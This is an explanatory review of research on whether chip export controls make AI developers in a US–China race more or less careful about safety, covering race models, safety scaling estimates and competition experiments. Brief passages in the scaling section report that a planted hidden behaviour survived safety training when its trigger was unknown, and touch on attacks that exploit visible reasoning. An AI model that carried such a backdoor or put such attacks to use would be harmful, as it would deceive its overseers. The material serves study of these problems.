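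Whether a handicap looks harmful can depend on this assumption. With θ at 0.5 and a tenfold price, the denied side becomes much less safe but wins only 24 percent of the time. If only the winner could cause a disaster and both sides made the choices in the table, the handicap would lower the chance of no disaster from 90 to 89.8 percent. When either side can cause a disaster, the same choices lower it from 81 to 78 percent. Competitors who knew that only the winner could cause a disaster would choose somewhat differently.

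Claim 3 shows how far the two assumptions can diverge. One competitor has a higher *B*, so it gets more performance from the same compute, and the question is which of the two should get compute at half price:

- If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive competitor is safer whenever θ is above −1, which covers nearly every plausible case.
- If anyone can cause a disaster and θ is low, subsidising the more productive competitor is worse than subsidising the other. It widens the gap, and the weaker competitor cuts safety corners to keep up.
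- If anyone can cause a disaster and θ is high enough, the more productive competitor is again the better choice. It faces less pressure and spends more on safety, while the weaker one would have cut corners in any case. At the highest values of θ in the paper's example, giving no subsidy at all is safer still.

US chip controls resemble a subsidy to the more productive side because both widen the gap. The analogy is loose, because Claim 3 compares two subsidies and doesn't establish that a handicap is better than leaving prices alone. Still, as with the Oxford model, the case for controls is stronger when only the winner could cause a disaster.

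### Helping the more careful competitor

Jensen and colleagues find that an advantage for the leader is good for safety only in some cases. Supporters of chip controls could argue that it always is, because the leader is the more careful side.

In Claim 4, care is a belief about how hard safety is. A careful competitor thinks *A* is low, meaning safety takes a lot of compute, and a careless one thinks *A* is high. In the paper's example, the true value is 10, which the careful competitor knows and the careless one overestimates. If the overestimate is very large and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful competitor is safer. If the overestimate is moderate, subsidising the careless competitor can be safer. If any competitor can cause a disaster, even a very large difference in beliefs doesn't guarantee that subsidising the careful one is safer.

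An appendix models care as the weight that a competitor gives to a disaster (*d*). For many values of the other parameters, it is then safer to subsidise the less careful side. A careful competitor gives up little safety when it falls behind, but a less careful one cuts safety to catch up, and the careful one may be unable to compensate by putting more into its own safety. If the less careful competitor gets the advantage, it feels less pressure and has more to put into safety.

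*Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* tests price increases directly, so for this version of care their effects don't have to be inferred from subsidies. Raising the careful competitor's price was safer than raising the other's, both at θ = 0.5 and at θ = 1.5. The exception was when the careful competitor was also the more productive one, as many people in Washington would describe the United States. In that case, it was better for the careful competitor to pay less over a middle range of θ, but the range shrank as the difference in care grew. Jensen was not sure what caused these results, but one suspicion was that every competitor in the model always wants at least a little performance, so a rival at a disadvantage takes more risks instead of giving up.

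At θ = 1.5, raising the careless side's price made a disaster less likely than leaving prices unchanged, but it reduced the risk less than the same increase on the careful side would have. At θ = 0.5, raising the careless side's price made a disaster more likely. A government that uses chip controls against a somewhat less careful rival therefore can't assume that its own side's better safety habits will make up for the rival's weaker precautions.

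Jensen concludes in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* that changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety. A discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. The equivalent for chip controls would be a licence that depends on the buyer's safety practices.

### Limits of the model

The four claims rest on numerical results rather than proofs, because the model's equations have no simple solution. The authors wrote a program in which each competitor in turn picks its best response to the others until none wants to change its choice. They solved the model at many combinations of parameters and accepted a claim if it held at all of them. They describe the claims as "robust observations about the model's behavior".

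Competitors in the model also can't leave the race. According to the paper, the model probably handles extreme cases badly, when a competitor would prefer to produce nothing. The worked example runs into this problem when θ is 0.5 and the denied side's price is a hundred times the leader's. The denied side would then do better by dropping to almost no performance, and the calculation stops giving a sensible answer. The model therefore can't settle whether denial makes a rival give up, which was the main question of the previous section.

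These models treat compute as the only input and give it two uses, safety and performance. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) adds a third, serving customers. A laboratory that needs compute for safety can then take it from customers without slowing its research, and one that has lost chips could protect its safety work in the same way. In Gan's baseline, the laboratory loses less by taking compute from customers than from research if the compute freed at the end of the race can go to customers at once. But Gan models a single regulated laboratory and represents its rival as a fixed deadline, so the rival cannot respond to what the laboratory does.

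Gan also makes a different assumption about safety, that knowledge of how to make AI safe grows with the share of compute a laboratory gives to safety research, whatever the total amount. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. On these assumptions, a laboratory that lost half its chips and kept its shares would learn about safety as fast as before, while its capability research slowed down. It would have more time to prepare for each new level of capability, but it would also be exposed to the dangers of each level for longer. Jensen and colleagues would predict that the same loss of chips would reduce safety if θ were low. Neither paper has data that could show which prediction is right. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of countries that agree to restrain AI, also leaves total compute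 out of its safety equation and lists this among its limitations.

### Measurements of how safety scales with compute

Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI, and Jensen acknowledges in another post, *Safety and performance with competing managers*, that the model can't supply the true values. The performance equation has better support. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), tenfold increases in training compute have improved performance by predictable amounts for models of very different sizes, though the pattern could break down beyond current experience.

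Researchers can measure how fast safety compute must grow to keep the odds of avoiding disaster constant. It must grow in proportion to Xp^(θβ/α). If that exponent is below 1, safety needs a shrinking share of compute as systems grow, and by Claim 1 a general shortage makes developers less safe. If it is above 1, safety needs a growing share, and a shortage makes developers safer.

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) estimates exponents of this kind, having set the rules for judging them in advance. The first estimate uses published data on small Pythia models that other researchers had trained to sort messages and then hardened against attacks. For the rest, Canale took Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and trained each until it met a safety target.

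| Safety target | Exponent | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting attacks on a spam filter | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Giving few false answers | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Rarely stating risky aims, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |
| Removing a planted hidden behaviour, trigger known | 1.01 | too wide to judge |

The first three exponents are clearly below 1. For the spam filter, the smallest model needed defences that used about 0.3 percent of its original training compute, and the largest needed about 0.03 percent. A developer limited to smaller models would need a larger share of its compute to reach the same standard. That is the θ = 0.5 case, in which denying a rival compute makes it less safe, although shares this small would take little from any developer's budget.

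Canale makes no claim about the most advanced systems, and there are good reasons not to extend this result to them. Among the Qwen models, the exponents for false answers and risky aims rose towards 1 at the larger sizes. In a simple model that adds up the compute needed for each risk, the fastest-growing need eventually dominates, so a single risk with an exponent above 1 would eventually matter more than several with exponents below 1. Hidden faults may be such a risk. When the trainer did not know what triggered the planted behaviour, it survived safety training in four of the five models that Canale tried. The estimates also leave out the compute used to find faults, although evaluation alone took 45 to 71 percent of the chip time for models of 3 billion parameters and up.

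*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), the source of the spam-filter data, also compares how much compute the defender and the attacker need. For a model of a given size, doubling the defender's compute increases the compute the attacker needs, but by less than a factor of two. Larger models shift the balance towards the defender, so a developer confined to smaller ones would lose that benefit.

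Some safety depends on compute used after training. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, gave two OpenAI models more time to reason before answering. In many but not all cases, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero. A company with too few chips to let its models reason for long would lose some of that protection. But Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning made models easier to attack when the attacker could read the reasoning. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning, so extra compute may not make such models safer.

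"Safety tax" now also has a narrower meaning. *Safety Tax* (2025) uses it for the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training. In its experiments, training a model to reason made it less safe, and later safety training restored the safety but removed some of the reasoning ability. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the original model and proposes a training method to avoid it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several other attempts, including one that freezes the parts of a model most important for reasoning. These studies show that the trade-off exists and that better methods may reduce it, but they don't measure θ, which describes how the cost of safety changes as performance grows. Earlier work that Canale reviews did compare model sizes, and found that safety training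 made models below about 10 billion parameters less able but slightly improved models of 13 billion and 52 billion. If this pattern holds, the tax falls most heavily on developers that can afford only small models.

AI agents that do safety research could make compute matter more to that research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. In seven days, two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the strong model's potential. Agents running the company's Claude model then raised that to 97 percent in five more days, for about $18,000. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set similar agents to work on ten known faults, such as deception and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. An agent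 cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, and each training run took about half an hour on one chip.

At those prices, a chip shortage would not stop a Chinese laboratory from correcting known faults, but it might hinder work on harder ones. Chen and colleagues expect some of these to appear only when a model works on its own for days, so finding and correcting them could take many long runs. They worry that safety may then improve more slowly than capability, even at a developer with plenty of compute.

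## Models of what the leader does with its lead

Hard safety problems take time as well as chips, and supporters of chip controls argue that a longer lead provides that time. A leader far enough ahead can stop to test and fix its systems before anyone overtakes it, and a rival that sees the leader stop has less reason to hurry. In the models of the previous two sections, each side chooses its level of safety once. Several models from 2026 add time or a choice between pausing and racing, so they can show when a leader would pause and what its rival would do in the meantime.

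### How long a pause a lead allows

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, calculates how long a leading country could stop before a follower caught up. The two countries race through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main version, the first country to finish ends the danger for both. The follower makes no choices in this part of the paper. It researches at full speed and, by assumption, learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

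The follower's own research moves it forward at speed *a*, and ideas spreading from the leader close a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If *a* is constant and the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the follower catches up after this many months:

T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

The leader's ideas help the follower less as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the size of the lead suggests. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and needs 12 months to catch up.

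If both countries race at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe in this example is 80 percent. If the leader stops for those 12 months but continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. If each country's AI instead remains dangerous until that country finishes the takeoff, the same pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 94 percent, because the follower still finishes with its own weaker precautions. Gan took the underlying risk levels from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, and presents them as illustrations.

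Chip controls lengthen the pause only slightly. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends the catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months, and cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5. Halving the spread of ideas, for example through better security, extends it to 14.9 months.

The ranking of security above chip controls depends on how little research the follower can do alone. At equal capability, Gan's follower researches at only 13 percent of the leader's speed. Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory researches 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart, which implies 53 percent. At that speed, based on Gan's figures for closer rivals, the follower would catch up in 6.0 to 7.6 months. By Gan's rule for small changes, cutting the follower's own research by 10 percent would then add about 0.6 months, and cutting the spread of ideas by 10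 percent would add less than 0.2. If Parrack is right, the leader has less time than in Gan's example, but chip controls extend it more than security does.

A leader can also waste its lead by slowing down at the wrong moment. Gan tests a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk. The ceiling lowers the chance that the leader, considered alone, causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, but it raises the overall chance from 80 to 97 percent. It slows the leader mostly near the end, so the follower catches up when the technology is most dangerous. Limiting research to 5 percent of compute from the start, with 25 percent for safety, lowers the overall chance to 41 percent.

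### Whether the leader would slow down

A leader far enough ahead to pause may still prefer to race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without government intervention, and think the results may also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster could occur that would end both firms' profits. Only a disaster can end the race. Neither firm chooses how much to spend on safety, and the firm that is behind adds no risk.

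A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β. Racing exposes both firms to a risk λ per unit of time. If the risk grows with the distance above the threshold, λ is the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable. For firms that start level, there are three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and keeping pace with safety is not. The extra growth from racing is worth more than the risk.
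- If λ lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both are equilibria. Each firm holds back only if it expects the other to do so.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Slowing down pays even against a rival that always races.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. The risk λ is 0.9, which is between the limits, so the firms are in the middle case. A leader with a small lead gets 0.345 from racing. If it slows down and the rival never does, it gets 0.340. If the rival will slow down after catching up, the leader gets about 0.37 from slowing down, according to the paper's formulas.

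Even in the cooperative equilibrium, the laggard doesn't slow down when the leader does. It races until it catches up, and after that both firms advance only as fast as safety work allows. The leader therefore gives up its lead in return for the rival's later restraint.

A longer lead postpones that reward, which can change the leader's choice. Suppose the risk above the threshold is constant at 0.9 and the other values match the example, including the discount rate of 3. The formulas imply that a leader at the safety threshold slows down if its lead is less than about 0.29, which is what a firm gains by racing for 0.29 units of time. With a longer lead, it races permanently. A denial policy that widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 would therefore make this leader race instead of slowing down. If the risk were above 1, the leader would slow down regardless of its lead.

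Greater danger encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Tan's, because the models differ in what a leader can achieve alone. Fudenberg and Koh's leader reduces the risk by slowing down, since only the most capable system is dangerous, while Tan's leader expects its rival to deploy even if it holds back.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, the firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle case, provided the risk never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, cooperation survives only if the delay between development and release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within companies, such as METR, could shorten that delay.

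### Whether the rival slows down too

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories passing through the same takeoff period. Each chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research, while the share for safety is fixed at 5 percent. Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain. When the laboratories race, they use half their compute for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent.

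When only one laboratory slows down, a rival's reaction depends on its own chance of winning, *p*. In Gan's payoff function, arriving a month earlier improves a laboratory's position in the contest by κΠp(1 − p)/(Πp + B). Here Π is the prize, *B* is what a surviving laboratory has even if it loses, and κ measures how much a head start helps. The table uses Gan's baseline values, Π = 3*B* and κ = 0.075.

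| Rival's chance of winning | Gain from arriving a month earlier |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.56% |
| 20% | 2.25% |
| 33% | 2.50% |
| 50% | 2.25% |
| 70% | 1.52% |

A leader that slows down raises its rival's chance of winning. If that chance is already above one-third, the rival gains less from hurrying, so it slows down too. If the chance is below one-third, the rival gains more from hurrying and uses the leader's slowdown to catch up. Gan gives this condition only for laboratories that start out equal, but the same payoff function also covers unequal ones.

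By this reasoning, cutting a weak rival's chance of winning from 33 to 10 percent by denying it compute reduces its incentive to hurry, and a leader that then pauses restores some of that incentive. The rival becomes more likely to slow down if a bigger prize lowers the turning point or a long enough pause moves the rival past it.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the laggard chooses its own safety, but only between two levels. Two states compete to develop superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all economically relevant work. Each either pauses to make its system completely safe, or races and accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. They choose once, and the race ends when one succeeds. *C* is the harm from losing control of the AI, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.

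The next table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and small differences in capability matter a lot (an uncertainty of 0.1). With a lead of 0.3, the leader wins 95 percent of the time if both states make the same choice. A laggard that races while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent. The table shows the chance of catastrophe in brackets.

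| *C* | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race (15%) | Leader pauses, laggard races (3%) |
| 3 | Both pause (0%) or both race (15%) | Leader pauses, laggard races (3%) |
| 5 | Both pause (0%) or both race (15%) | Both pause (0%) |

A long lead is useful if states care little about losing control, because it makes the leader confident enough to pause. If they care moderately (*C* = 3), two equal states might both pause if they trusted each other, but a state that is far behind races. If they care more (*C* = 5), a long lead removes the danger that both will race. The model assumes that both states have the same *C* and that the loser never finishes its own system. A RAND model of a similar choice suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

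*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety in a race to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI). More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can then spend more on both safety and capability. Restricting compute could raise the risk in that case, although chip controls take resources from only one side. The summary also reports that rivals should slow down if they believe another firm's commitment to caution.

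### How long both sides could hold back

If a rival would use a pause to catch up, the leader could ask it to pause at the same time. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Its plan includes a five-year pause agreed between the United States and China. The second half of *Agreements Have a Clock* is about how long such an agreement could last.

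Both countries can now choose to pause or to advance in secret. In Gan's example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0 to each, and an undetected advance is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the race resumes and the cheater gets 1.0. A 32 percent chance of timely detection is therefore enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating falls to 3.2 − 0.32 × 2.2, or about 2.5, the same as from a mutual pause.

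Inspectors have to find a secret advance before the follower overtakes the leader, and they have less time as the follower's stock of chips grows. At the start of the pause the follower would need 12 months to catch up. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although neither side's AI has improved. Faster detection costs more, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In the example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

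Denial would probably extend this limit by slowing the growth of the follower's compute. The limit is 18.9 months with a doubling time of six months, and 10.9 months with a doubling time of three. But denial may also make the leader more likely to win if the race resumes, which shortens the limit because the follower then gains less from cooperating. If the leader's expected share of control after a race rises from 50 to 55 percent, the limit falls to 10.8 months, and at 60 percent it falls to 2.9. *Agreements Have a Clock* doesn't combine the two effects, so the net result for a particular set of chip controls is unclear.

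### What leaders have done with a lead

US developers and their government have so far done more to test and report on AI than to slow it down. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Roussel and colleagues list the political measures that followed, including a US order to share safety test results with the government and a network of national safety institutes. None of these measures limits the speed of development.

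Calls to slow down became more common in 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing capability research so that safety work could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, and even requiring every laboratory to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent, because each would put the rest into capability research.

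On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks and use the time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

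In December, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This may be partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so the company can make up much of the lost time when training starts. In Gan's model of laboratories, halving the share of compute spent on research delays the end of the takeoff period by only about four months, from 18 to 22.1, because the total stock of compute keeps growing.

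The six-week delay is also short compared with the six to nine months by which US laboratories are thought to lead Chinese ones, and it applies to only one US laboratory. It is too soon after the announcement to know whether Chinese developers will slow down in response or use the time to catch up.

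## Experiments and simulation games on competitors who fall behind

Because researchers cannot rerun the race between the United States and China under different chip controls, they can instead have people compete under fixed rules and record what those who fall behind choose to do. These races are short and the prizes are small, but they test the models' assumptions about how people behave.

### An AI race for two players

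In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to run a company in a race for "technological supremacy". Both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round, under these rules:

- A Safe move took a player one step forward, and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps.
- An Unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more than a Safe one in that round, whatever the rival did.
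- The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so nobody knew when the race would end.
- The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. Players who finished level shared them.
- A winner who had made Unsafe moves could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

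When the maximum chance of a setback was 60 percent, a player who won after choosing Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of one. Only the winner could suffer a setback, and it did not harm the rival.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a separate gambling task to predict who would choose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk. The researchers later added the group with a 10 percent maximum risk, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. People apparently noticed when the risk was very low, but did not distinguish between a high risk and a very high one.

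The finding in the paper's title came from an exploratory analysis, begun after the planned tests failed. It covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onwards. The effect of a participant's position depended on what both players had done in the previous round. The table converts the coefficients of the fullest regression into odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of an Unsafe choice divided by the chance of a Safe one. A figure above 1 means that an Unsafe choice is more likely than when the players are level.

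| Previous round | One step ahead | One step behind |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 0.74 | 1.34 |
| Participant chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Participant chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| Both chose Unsafe | 1.23 | 0.81 |

If both players chose Safe in the previous round, a participant who would choose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when level would choose it 57 percent of the time when one step behind. This is a modest increase for a large gap, because a rival must make two more Unsafe moves to gain a full step. If the participant chose Unsafe in the previous round, the effect reverses, and participants who are behind are less likely to choose Unsafe again.

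The evidence for the first row is thin. Its p-value is 0.048, so if position had no effect, chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in twenty. When the researchers left out what each participant had chosen in the first round, the p-value rose to 0.113. Participants chose Safe only about 42 percent of the time, so both players chose it in at most about two-fifths of rounds. In the simpler regressions, which don't include the interaction between position and previous moves, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but that could also be chance.

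The rival's behaviour had a clearer effect. When participants had just played Safe, their odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe (p = 0.002), which is roughly the effect of falling two steps behind. The regression that the researchers had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to play Unsafe more often than others throughout, gives a factor of only 1.3 (p = 0.057). Part of the larger figure may therefore come from differences between pairs rather than from responses to the rival's last move.

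### Why the laggards in this race are hard to interpret

Nobody in the experiment fell behind because of outside interference. Both players had the same number of rounds and the same choices, so a player could fall behind only by choosing Safe more often than the rival. The rules therefore guarantee that winners chose Unsafe more often than losers. In each pair, the participant who was behind was the more cautious one, and that caution may hide some of the effect of falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han say that their figures are associations and do not isolate causes.

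The payments also make it hard to tell why participants who were behind chose Unsafe. They could have been trying to catch up, or they could have given up on the prize and been collecting extra points. Only winners suffered setbacks, so a participant with no hope of winning could choose Unsafe and earn 1.4 extra points per round at no risk.

The paper's theoretical model includes a strategy of this second kind, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move. Against a rival that always chooses Unsafe, the copier stays half a step behind and loses, scoring 16.6 points in a race of average length (nine rounds). Choosing Unsafe from the start would lead to a tie, which is worth an average of 27.2 points when the maximum risk is 60 percent but only 6.8 when it is 90 percent. At 90 percent, a player therefore scores more by deliberately losing than by tying. The copier still chooses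 Unsafe in every round after the first, so here, as in the Oxford model, falling behind does not make a player careful.

The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Participants who were behind may have been somewhat more likely to stop being careful after a round in which both sides had been careful. The evidence is stronger that people respond to a rival's recklessness with their own. If governments and laboratories behave the same way, the leader's conduct could affect a laggard's safety choices as much as the size of the lead does.

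These participants were very different from a government or a laboratory. Their average age was 28, and 44 percent were South African. They received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of at most £5. A setback wiped out one person's bonus, whereas an AI disaster could harm people on both sides of the race and many outside it.

### Risk-taking by rank in older contests

Economists studied risk-taking by competitors who fall behind in other contests long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Professional weightlifting provides good data because lifters must announce the weight they will attempt, so researchers can measure the risk a lifter chose separately from the result. Choosing a heavier weight is riskier, since it raises both the score for a successful lift and the chance of failure.

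Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, followed 3,763 weightlifters through Olympic Games and World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared the weights each lifter announced at different points in the same competition, so differences in ability between lifters could not explain the results. Lifters took the least risk when they were in first place. The weight they announced rose steadily as their rank fell to sixth, where they attempted about 1.8 kg more than they would have in the lead. Below sixth place the extra risk shrank, and from about seventeenth place they behaved much like leaders.

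This resembles the capable laggard result, in which a competitor gambles while it still has a chance and stops when it has none. But here risk-taking peaks at sixth place, not just behind the leader. The prizes may explain this, because three lifters win medals and someone in sixth place is close to a reward without being close to first. The two largest increases in risk-taking between neighbouring places were from first to second and from third to fourth, where a lifter drops out of the gold medal position or out of the medals. In a race with one big prize, risk-taking might peak nearer the front, but the weightlifting data cannot show that.

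Distance from other competitors mattered as well as rank. Genakos and Pagliero found that lifters attempted 1.2 kg more than usual if the rival just above them was close and the one just below was far behind, and 1.2 kg less in the opposite situation. A competitor that can catch up and has little to lose by failing takes the most risk. Chip controls that leave a laggard within reach of the leader but well ahead of everyone else would put it in that position.

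But the extra risk was small. Each additional kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so the heavier weight raised the sixth-place lifter's risk of failure by only about two points. Being near the top had a larger effect on performance. With the same weight on the bar, lifters were at least 10 percent more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute mainly to psychological pressure. Lifters also failed more often at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships. If pressure affected AI laboratories in the same way, the leader would make more mistakes without choosing to take more risk, which none of the race models allows for.

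A later study of the same sport, *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (2024), treats a lifter's current rank as a reference point, so that a possible rise in rank feels like a gain and a possible fall feels like a loss. People who think this way care about losing a place even if it doesn't affect their final chances. A competitor that has just lost ground might therefore gamble more than one that has been behind for years.

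In a laboratory experiment, Nieken and Sliwka (2008), *Risk-Taking Tournaments*, had pairs of players choose at the same time between a safe and a risky strategy, sometimes with one player ahead. In their model, the best choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' gambles tend to succeed or fail together. For example, a player who is one point behind might have a gamble that adds or subtracts two points with equal probability. If the leader plays safe, the trailing player wins half the time. If the leader makes the same gamble and always gets the same result, the trailing player never wins. Most participants behaved roughly as the model predicted. By this reasoning, a Chinese AI lab has less to gain from a risky shortcut that its US rivals could copy than from one that only it can use.

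*Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* found no support for the idea that competitors who are behind in the final stage take more risks because they have nothing to lose. Its data came from professional teams that started on unequal terms and had clear incentives to win. Weightlifters' risk-taking is easy to measure because they publicly choose how much weight to attempt. In a team sport, the effect may be harder to see, or it may be absent.

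### Patent races and players who start behind

Chip controls are a handicap imposed from outside, and the nearest equivalent comes from experiments on patent races, where players decide in each round how much to spend on research and the first to reach a target wins. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, gave some players a head start over others. Players put in the most effort when they were tied, less when they were ahead and least when they were behind. Those who started behind were also less likely to win. An imposed handicap therefore seems to discourage people, at least from spending on research.

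Both leaders and followers invested more after a round in which knowledge spilled over between them. A laggard under chip controls may therefore stay motivated if it keeps learning from the leader's published work or copied models.

An older experiment found less discouragement. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a theory in which the leader invests more than the follower and the race approaches a monopoly as the gap grows. In the laboratory, leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and a wider gap did not bring the race closer to a monopoly. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support. *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) studied races with no fixed end and several prizes. In such races, theory predicts either lasting competition or an entrenched leader, and small changes in the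 parameters can determine which, so it would be unwise to expect a precise threshold at which a real laggard gives up.

Patent races include no safety choice, so these results cannot show whether a discouraged follower would also be less careful about safety. An experiment to test compute denial would have to combine the handicap that Kassab and Xie imposed with the choice between Safe and Unsafe moves.

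The effect of such a handicap can be calculated for the AI race described above, with nine rounds and a maximum risk of 60 percent. The calculation assumes that the leader always chooses Safe and that the handicap shortens every step the laggard takes by the same percentage.

| Reduction in the laggard's steps | Unsafe moves needed to win | Chance of a setback after winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 9 | 7% |
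| 10% | 3 of 9 | 20% |
| 20% | 5 of 9 | 33% |
| 30% | 8 of 9 | 53% |
| 40% | Cannot win | None |

Up to a point, each increase in the handicap raises the risk the laggard must accept to win. Beyond a reduction of one-third, the laggard cannot win, and the danger of a setback disappears. But it would still choose Unsafe in every round for the extra points, so a useful experiment would also need to include a disaster that a losing player could cause.

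### Simulation games with governments and companies

In a simulation game, players take the roles of governments or companies and can try anything that the person running the game accepts, whereas participants in laboratory experiments can only choose from the moves on their screens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of one such game, *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, usually two governments and two technology companies, race to develop AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, a team takes up to two political actions, openly or in secret, and divides its research effort among capability, safety and other projects.

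Players denied each other compute, though often the Chinese team restricted the US supply, the reverse of US chip controls. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the main reason for the Chinese team's moves against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC has most of its factories. China invaded and took over the factories or blocked Taiwan's chip exports, which left US companies short of chips. Some games also included a naval blockade of China. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, such disruptions slowed AI research without stopping it and made the teams trust each other less. They do not report whether a team that lost chips then spent a smaller share of its research on safety.

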